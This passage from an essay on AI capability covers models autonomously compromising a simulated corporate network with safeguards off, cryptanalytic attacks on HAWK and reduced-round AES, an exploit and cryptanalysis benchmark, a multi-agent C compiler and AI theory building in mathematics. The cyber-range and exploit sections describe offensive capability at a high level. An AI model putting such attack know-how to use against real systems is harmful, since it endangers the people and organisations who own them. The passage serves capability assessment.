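Luck is unlikely to explain these results. A model with a 78 percent success rate would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs. The scores also don't depend on picking the best of many runs, as pass@k scores do, though each run was long enough for a lot of trial and error.

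Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes the institute's technical report as saying that, to succeed, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and "combined what they learned across systems". They also built or repaired their own tools, and devised new techniques when they met unfamiliar obstacles. This work drew on knowledge of communication protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. The institute had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier networks. The work amounts to original security research, and the models had no solution to reproduce because nobody had designed one.

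The conditions favoured the models. The institute tested them with their safeguards off. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to notice an attack and respond. One important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

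A setup error helped the models too. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's explanation that the models could reach more internal systems at the start than it had intended. They did not have to break in from outside, so the test does not show whether they could have built the first part of the chain. The next version will include starting positions both outside and inside the network.

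Another outside test of GPT-6 Astra used real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones, 39 percent of hard ones and none at the highest level, elite. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14, 15, 17 and zero percent. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so people's estimates of difficulty seem as unreliable here as they were for First Proof's mathematical problems.

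### Breaking ciphers

Cryptanalysis, the search for attacks on encryption and similar schemes, combines the mathematics of the last two sections with the practical tests of this one. Anthropic published two cryptanalysis results by Mythos Preview in July 2026.

The first example is an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, which had survived two years of expert review. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether one could be found in HAWK. The model found one and built the attack on it. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the work needed to recover a key from an estimated 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but would need keys twice as long for the same security. This is a clear case of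 composition because the model combined an existing theorem with a newly found symmetry that met its exact condition.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the HAWK attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together. One considered the key idea but rejected it too early, a second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The person in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

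The second result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in 10 rounds or more, and researchers study weaker versions with fewer. The best previous attack of its kind on seven rounds had to try 256 possible values at one stage and look each of them up in a large table. The model invented a way of labelling the table's entries that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The new labels took longer to calculate, which would have cancelled some of the gain, so the model also changed other parts of the attack. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it is still impractical because it needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted with the same key.

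The AES attack also cost about $100,000, and the model needed encouragement. Its first response was that there was nothing to find in the most studied cipher. A researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and the model then redesigned its own harness to look for new ideas. The researcher later suggested the seven-round version. Over the next three days, the model received only three further substantial prompts, with instructions to look for new attacks, not to switch to another cipher and not to settle for easy results.

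None of these prompts contained any cryptography. Goedecke argues in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* that models often fail because they underestimate their abilities, and that a person only has to keep them going. That is mostly right, but prompting the model also took judgement, both to set the target and to reject results that weren't worth publishing. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it before they were confident that it was correct.

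### CryptanalysisBench

Two successes don't show how often models fail, but a benchmark published at the same time does. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, collected 191 schemes, most of them entries in US competitions to choose cryptographic standards. For 49 of them, people had already published practical attacks. For nearly all the others, no practical attack was known, so the researchers also made three weakened versions of each. A model had to submit a program that won against freshly chosen secrets. The table gives the percentage of schemes that each model broke in at least one of two runs:

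| Model | Known attack | No known attack, weakest version | Strongest of the weakened versions | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7 | 35.7 | 16.9 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5 | 19.3 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5 | 22.1 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3 | 14.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |

The full-strength column is less impressive than it looks, because only two of the 14 schemes that the models broke at full strength had real flaws in their design. Ten had bugs in the sample code, and two had gaps in their specifications. As far as the researchers know, nobody had reported either design flaw before. One was in SpoC, where two models independently found the same way to recover the entire key with only two queries. The other was in KINDI, where Mythos 5 built an attack that exploits an error in the designers' published security proof. The SpoC attack is new but short, so it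 is better evidence of novelty than of the ability to build something large.

If the models had relied mainly on recall, they should have done best on schemes whose published attacks they could remember. Yet every model failed on the same three of the 49 schemes with known attacks, although those attacks had been published years earlier. On most unsolved tasks, the models identified the right weakness and often named the intended attack, but ran out of time before they had a working program. Mythos 5 did better than the others mainly because it could complete the attacks it started. Supplying the published paper did not help consistently. In one case, the paper led the model away from an attack it had found on its own and towards one that needed much more computation.

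One scheme, AIMer, served as a check on memory, because researchers published the attack on it in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attacker sees the scheme run on the same secret with many different public settings, and fewer settings make the attack harder. The simpler of the two published methods uses a standard technique and needs about 109 settings. Two models improved on that technique with a trick that needs about 24, and two others succeeded only when the number of settings was unlimited. No model reproduced the main published method, which relies on more sophisticated algebra.

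On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced what may be the most important cryptographic results from language models. Each company had independently found mathematical flaws in some of the encryption methods that the internet relies on, through tests of unreleased models. The new US standards designed to resist quantum computers don't have these flaws. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the models needed a new idea or a long search through known ones.

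### Known techniques, applied patiently

The usual reply is that the models apply techniques people invented and succeed through persistence. Much of the evidence supports this. Mozilla saw no new classes of flaw, and most of the attacks on weakened ciphers came from textbook families. Carlini and colleagues say that models "grind through" tedious steps quickly. They found the OpenBSD flaw in a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

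A chain can be a new whole, though, even if every technique in it is familiar, so the reply that the pieces and methods are old does not count against composition. Human attackers also work mostly with techniques that others invented.

A better objection is that the pieces came together through patience, meaning many repeated attempts. This can explain a lot on the Firefox test. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0.8 percent of attempts, so if its attempts were independent, about 160 of them would give the same chance of success as one attempt by Mythos Preview. A tester who could run 160 attempts and check the results would hardly notice the difference between the models. But patience does not explain why Mythos Preview needed far fewer attempts.

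GPT-6 Astra's scores on old and recent flaws suggest that it still relies partly on memory. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on the public version of ExploitBench and 39 percent on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. The model may have read about some of the older flaws. The recent ones may also be harder to exploit, since the public version included only flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected would allow full control. The 39 percent is still the better estimate of what the model can do without a solution to remember.

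Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that only make an attack tedious from hard barriers that no amount of routine work removes. If the patience explanation is right, and models have only known techniques and patience, they should wear down the first kind and fail against the second. The results in April roughly fit this pattern. After several thousand scans, Mythos Preview had found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but it could not exploit any of them because of the layers of defence. In an outside test, it also found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

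The December result fits the explanation less well. Zero Energy had no planted weakness, and the Astra models got through by devising techniques and tools during the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, also capable and persistent, never succeeded. The missing defences and the head start leave some doubt about how hard the barriers were. A repeat from outside the network, with those defences switched on, would be a much better test of whether the models can do more than persistently apply known techniques.

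## Large programs, theories and other wholes

Most of the proofs and exploits so far are fairly compact, and a machine can check whether they work. It is harder to keep the parts of something much larger consistent, and harder still to build something good when no machine can check its quality. This section looks at large programs to see how models handle size, and at theories to see how they do without a verifier.

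### A compiler of 100,000 lines

The C compiler that Howard dismissed as style transfer is an example of a large program with little novelty. Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on it in early 2026. Each copy ran in a loop in which it wrote a small file to claim a task, changed the code, merged its changes with those of the other copies and moved on to the next task. No copy was in charge, and each usually picked the next obvious problem.

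After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, the compiler was about 100,000 lines long. It passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites and could build the core of the Linux operating system, called the kernel, for three types of processor. The copies wrote 140 million tokens. Assuming ten tokens a line, the finished program contains about a million, so more than 99 percent of what they wrote was presumably reasoning, commands, notes and code that was not kept.

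Carlini specified a few features of the design and left the rest to Claude. He spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback, because Claude would solve the wrong problem if the tests were not nearly perfect. At first the work was easy to divide, since there were hundreds of independent tests and each copy of Claude could work on a different failing one.

The Linux kernel did not divide in this way. Every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the other copies' changes, so having 16 of them didn't help. To get round this, Carlini wrote a program that compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then worked, the fault was not in the files compiled by Claude's compiler. If one file in 1,000 is at fault, halving the number of possible files each time finds it in about ten builds.

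In effect, Carlini replaced a test of the whole with tests of its parts, which greatly shortens the search for faults. Some pairs of files still failed together though each file worked separately, and finding those pairs took another technique. Claude built the parts and made most of them fit together, but a person worked out how to find the ones that didn't.

Near the end, the parts increasingly stopped fitting. New features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked before. Carlini added automatic checks to stop changes that broke existing code, but he still concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. A simple calculation shows why a project can stall like this. Suppose that fixing one fault creates b new ones on average, where b is less than 1. Clearing 100 faults then takes

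100 / (1 − b)

fixes, which is 200 if b is 0.5 and 1,000 if b is 0.9. If b reaches 1, the work never ends. The more the parts of a program depend on one another, the higher b is likely to be.

Claude's compiler failed to meet a limit on the total size of one part of Linux. On ordinary PCs, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage has to be smaller than 32 kilobytes. The compiler could produce correct 16-bit code, but it came to more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles this stage instead. Claude's compiler also produces slower programs than GCC, even with all of its own optimizations on and all of GCC's off. Because models often rewrite functions that already exist elsewhere in the code, Carlini had to have one copy of Claude merge duplicates.

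Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM framework that Howard mentioned, reviewed the code. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes him calling it a "competent textbook implementation", comparable to the work of a strong undergraduate team. Lattner thus agrees with Howard about novelty. But although the design was familiar, Claude still had to do a great deal of composition, because a textbook doesn't contain 100,000 lines that fit together.

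The limit Carlini found has probably moved since. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real projects, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile many of them. Several stronger models have come out since February.

According to The Indian Express, Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days in September. The result has 13 million lines, 130 times as many as the compiler. A similar translation of the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, had taken people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. The line count probably exaggerates the difference, since Claude's Lean proofs can be very padded, as its proof of the Riemann hypothesis was. Claude also followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof, so people had supplied the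 plan.

Even so, the comparison suggests that length is not the main obstacle, and models seem able to build very large structures when they can check how every part fits with the rest. Lean checks the proof of every lemma against an exact statement, and as long as the statement stays the same, a new proof can't break anything that relies on the lemma. A compiler's tests cover only a sample of the programs it might have to handle, so a change in one part can cause a fault elsewhere that the tests miss.

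### Problems and programmes

A theory is harder to check than a computer program. Daniel Litt, in his comments on the unit distance proof in the paper by Alon and colleagues, distinguishes between mathematicians who work on problems and those who work on programmes. A problem has a definite statement, and work on it ends with an answer. In a programme, people try to understand a whole area over many years, deciding which questions to ask as they go.

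Litt thinks that well-known open problems are seldom solved by a short, clever argument rather than a new theory. He counts Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture and the unit distance proof among the exceptions. He notes that the best autonomous work by AI had come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some, whereas a person chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. When he wrote this in May, AI had hardly affected his own field, arithmetic geometry, though he did not expect that to last.

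By October, some mathematicians thought it had not lasted elsewhere. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, told The Indian Express that OpenAI's internal model had "solved entire research programmes", and that young researchers had had little time to adapt. He spoke shortly after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results.

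Pingali may well be right that the model answered the main questions some groups were working on. But families in this release average about two manuscripts each, which looks more like many separate problems than a few long developments. Some papers did depend on others. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts together because a sign error in one invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two used. Still, two papers that rely on a third form a very small structure compared with a theory.

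Finishing a research programme is also different from starting one. In 1967 Robert Langlands wrote a letter proposing deep links between number theory and the study of symmetry. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the research it began continues, and has produced thousands of pages of mathematics and several Fields Medals. The letter was valuable because other people could learn from it what to look for. It would be extraordinary for a model to settle every conjecture in the letter, but this would not show that the model could have written it.

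Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, argued that solving problems is only a proxy for more valuable goals. The proxy worked well while proofs were scarce, because anyone who solved a hard problem usually learned a lot about the subject. He called open problems "lighthouses", which help people explore but are not the destination, and said that failed attempts can teach more than the final solution. His argument is mainly about what mathematicians should want from AI, but it also implies that solved problems are weaker evidence of theory building when a model solved them than when a person did, since the model may have reached the answers without developing the surrounding theory.

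### Inventing definitions

Theories usually depend on new definitions. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) separates finding an example of a known kind of object from inventing a new kind. Its best illustration is the quintic equation. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Some can still be solved this way, such as x⁵ − 2 = 0, which needs only a fifth root, but x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 has no solution of this form. Collecting more examples would not explain the difference. Évariste Galois explained it by assigning to each equation a group, the set of permissible rearrangements of its solutions, and showing that whether the equation can be solved this way depends on the group's structure.

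AlphaEvolve searches for an object of a kind that the problem has already named, such as a set or a sequence. Gangloff argues that a system which only recombines existing building blocks cannot reach a new kind of object, however long it runs. He describes current models as systems of this type, but acknowledges that this is a conjecture. His argument also depends on a clear distinction between a new kind of object and a new combination. Joseph-Louis Lagrange had studied rearrangements of an equation's solutions decades before Galois, so a critic could describe the Galois group as a combination too. Benson-Tilsen had the same difficulty with angular momentum.

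Sometimes nearly all the difficulty of a mathematical discovery is in finding the right definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) calls his second-best theorem "shockingly easy to prove". With the right preliminaries, the proof takes only a few pages, and the preliminaries are easier still. In Gowers's terms, the definitions would be most of the hint, so a benchmark that gave a model the definitions and asked for a proof would test only a small part of the discovery.

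The strongest candidates for a concept that came from a model are methods. Mathematicians have reused the idea behind the unit distance proof on other problems, and Axiom Math has extended the method behind the Riemann proof. In both cases, people adopted something a model had introduced, which is the kind of test Benson-Tilsen's position calls for. But they used it to answer questions people had already asked, and neither idea has yet reorganised a field as group theory did. The chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof is only a few weeks old, so it is too early to judge.

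Some leading mathematicians expect models to get much better at this. In a footnote in the paper by Alon and colleagues, Gowers guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. In July, at the congress where he received a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman predicted that models would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

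It will be difficult to tell when language models can do this. The First Proof organisers, who test models on unpublished problems, wrote in June that they had no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions (Abouzaid and colleagues). One option is to test whether a system can rediscover an old concept. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) uses the Euler characteristic, which for a solid with flat faces is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. This is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 for a cube and 4 − 6 + 4 = 2 for a triangular pyramid. The system sees data about such solids, is allowed to know only linear algebra, and has to formulate two definitions of the concept and connect them. This wouldn't be a fair test of a commercial language model, because its training data mentions the Euler characteristic many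 times.

For now, most evidence about open-ended work comes from individual mathematicians. In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2026) reports that models have more trouble with requests such as "come up with a good formula for X" than with proving or disproving a given statement. He estimated in August that models sped up his research by no more than about 15 percent, because the bottleneck was his own understanding.

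Pixton once asked a model to prove a statement using an approach he suggested. The answer had four substantial steps. The first contained a small observation he had missed, but the other three relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair those steps, then replaced all three with a better argument of his own. Here the model contributed a good new piece but did not build a sound proof around it. This is only one person's experience, and it predates the results of October and November.

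### Theories under blind review

Social science allows a more systematic comparison, because researchers can check a theory's predictions even if no machine can check the theory itself. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 25 language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students to explain why some academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality and others don't. Each participant wrote a causal theory and predicted which features, alone or in pairs, would be associated with such papers. Li and colleagues then compared the predictions with patterns in a large collection of papers.

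A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the data, 0 no agreement and −1 complete opposition:

| What participants predicted | Average model | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| Racial inequality, single features | 0.416 | 0.411 |
| Gender inequality, single features | 0.624 | 0.578 |
| Racial inequality, pairs of features | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| Gender inequality, pairs of features | near 0 | near 0 |

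The 78 possible pairs are the most relevant to composition, because participants had to predict how two features act together, which they could not work out from the effect of each one alone. The models were far better than people at this for racial inequality, but no better than chance for gender inequality, so their advantage may depend heavily on the subject.

Independent raters, blind to authorship, preferred the models' theories to people's. The models' theories had more causal paths and hidden variables, but the added complexity did not go with more accurate predictions, and Li and colleagues call it partly ornamental. People's theories were more accurate for a given amount of complexity. In a good theory, adding a causal path changes the predictions, which can then turn out to be wrong. Paths that do not improve the predictions make a theory larger without making it a better explanation,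 much as decorative steps in a chain of thought make it longer without affecting the answer.

People's theories also differed more from one another than the models' did, which helped when the researchers combined them. On single features for racial inequality, the average person and the average model were almost equally accurate, but the combined human prediction scored 0.584 and the combined model prediction 0.475. One reason is that combining predictions tends to cancel out the mistakes they don't share.

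The study has clear limits. The patterns in its data are correlations and don't establish causes, so a theory that predicted them badly could still be valuable. Only 17 of the 73 people had published on racial or gender inequality. A theory about one set of papers is also tiny compared with the theory of evolution. Still, the ratings are a reason not to judge large unchecked work by how impressive it looks, since expert presentation can make superficial additions hard to tell from real structure.

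### Lack of ability or lack of a training signal

Models could be weaker at theories than at proofs because they lack the ability, or because developers have had no good way to train them. Tao gives reasons to suspect that training is the cause. Proofs can be checked objectively and need no physical experiments, and models can learn from an enormous digital literature. AI companies therefore concentrated on mathematical problem solving. Tao says performance is much weaker where judgement is subjective, data is scarce or the work depends on the physical world.

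*The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) shows how hard it would be to supply the missing signal. In 1853 Bernhard Riemann offered his adviser, Carl Friedrich Gauss, three topics for a lecture he had to give to qualify as a teacher. Gauss reportedly chose the one Riemann was least prepared for, the foundations of geometry. The lecture introduced the general idea of a manifold, a space that one can study without placing it in a larger one. Mathematicians made the idea fully rigorous only in the twentieth century, and it became essential to Einstein's general theory of relativity decades after the lecture.

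Avigad points out, crediting the mathematician Matthew Ballard, that no reinforcement learning setup could have evaluated Riemann's choices, because their benefits were too diffuse and too far in the future. Reinforcement learning can reward a chain of moves that ends in a correct proof, but it has no comparable way to reward the choice of a definition. This explains why models are weak at building theories, but leaves open whether they could learn to do it.

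If a missing signal were the whole explanation, models should speed up progress wherever a cheap automatic score exists. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 note by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides a rough test. METR collected records of discoveries and looked for a change of pace around January 2026:

| Type of discovery | Some of the measures | Change of pace |
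|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | OpenSSL: 6 in all of 2025, 39 by 5 August 2026; curl: 9 in 2025, 36 by 24 June 2026 | Sharp acceleration |
| Mathematics | Three problems from five well-known lists solved with AI in 2026 | Probably some, but hard to measure |
| Optimization | Seven records, including a chess engine, file compression and the training of small networks | No clear acceleration |

The result for mathematics is already out of date. Six of the seven Millennium problems were open in August, and models have since helped settle two, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. In optimization, a computer can usually score each attempt, and AI systems have set some records. For instance, an engine by the company Hiverge cut the record time for training a small image classifier by about 23 percent. But METR found that recent gains of this sort were not unusually large by historical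 standards. The chess engine Stockfish has kept improving at about its usual rate, and METR could attribute only one small change in its code to a language model.

So an automatic score is not enough by itself. METR suggests that fields may differ because people have spent much more on searching for software flaws, because some problems suit language models better than others, or because AI companies are keeping their best improvements secret. Secrecy is plausible for AI training methods, but less so for a chess engine. METR also warns that AI agents did all the data collection and analysis, and that mistakes probably remain.

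A more direct test would be to reward models for building theories and see whether they improve. The reward for a definition could depend on how much it shortens later proofs. A definition that takes 50 lines and saves 10 lines in each of 200 proofs saves 1,950 lines overall, and Lean can verify that the shorter proofs still work. Gangloff discusses the general idea of scoring concepts by what follows from them, but objects that a score can be used to compare candidates and doesn't help a system work out what kind of thing to propose.

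Such a reward would also favour abbreviations that save space without helping anyone understand the subject, just as training on the blind ratings in the social science study would favour ornament. Training models this way would still be informative. If they began to produce definitions that mathematicians chose to use, the lack of a suitable training signal would have been much of the problem. If they produced only better abbreviations despite extensive training on varied mathematics, a lack of ability would become the more likely explanation.
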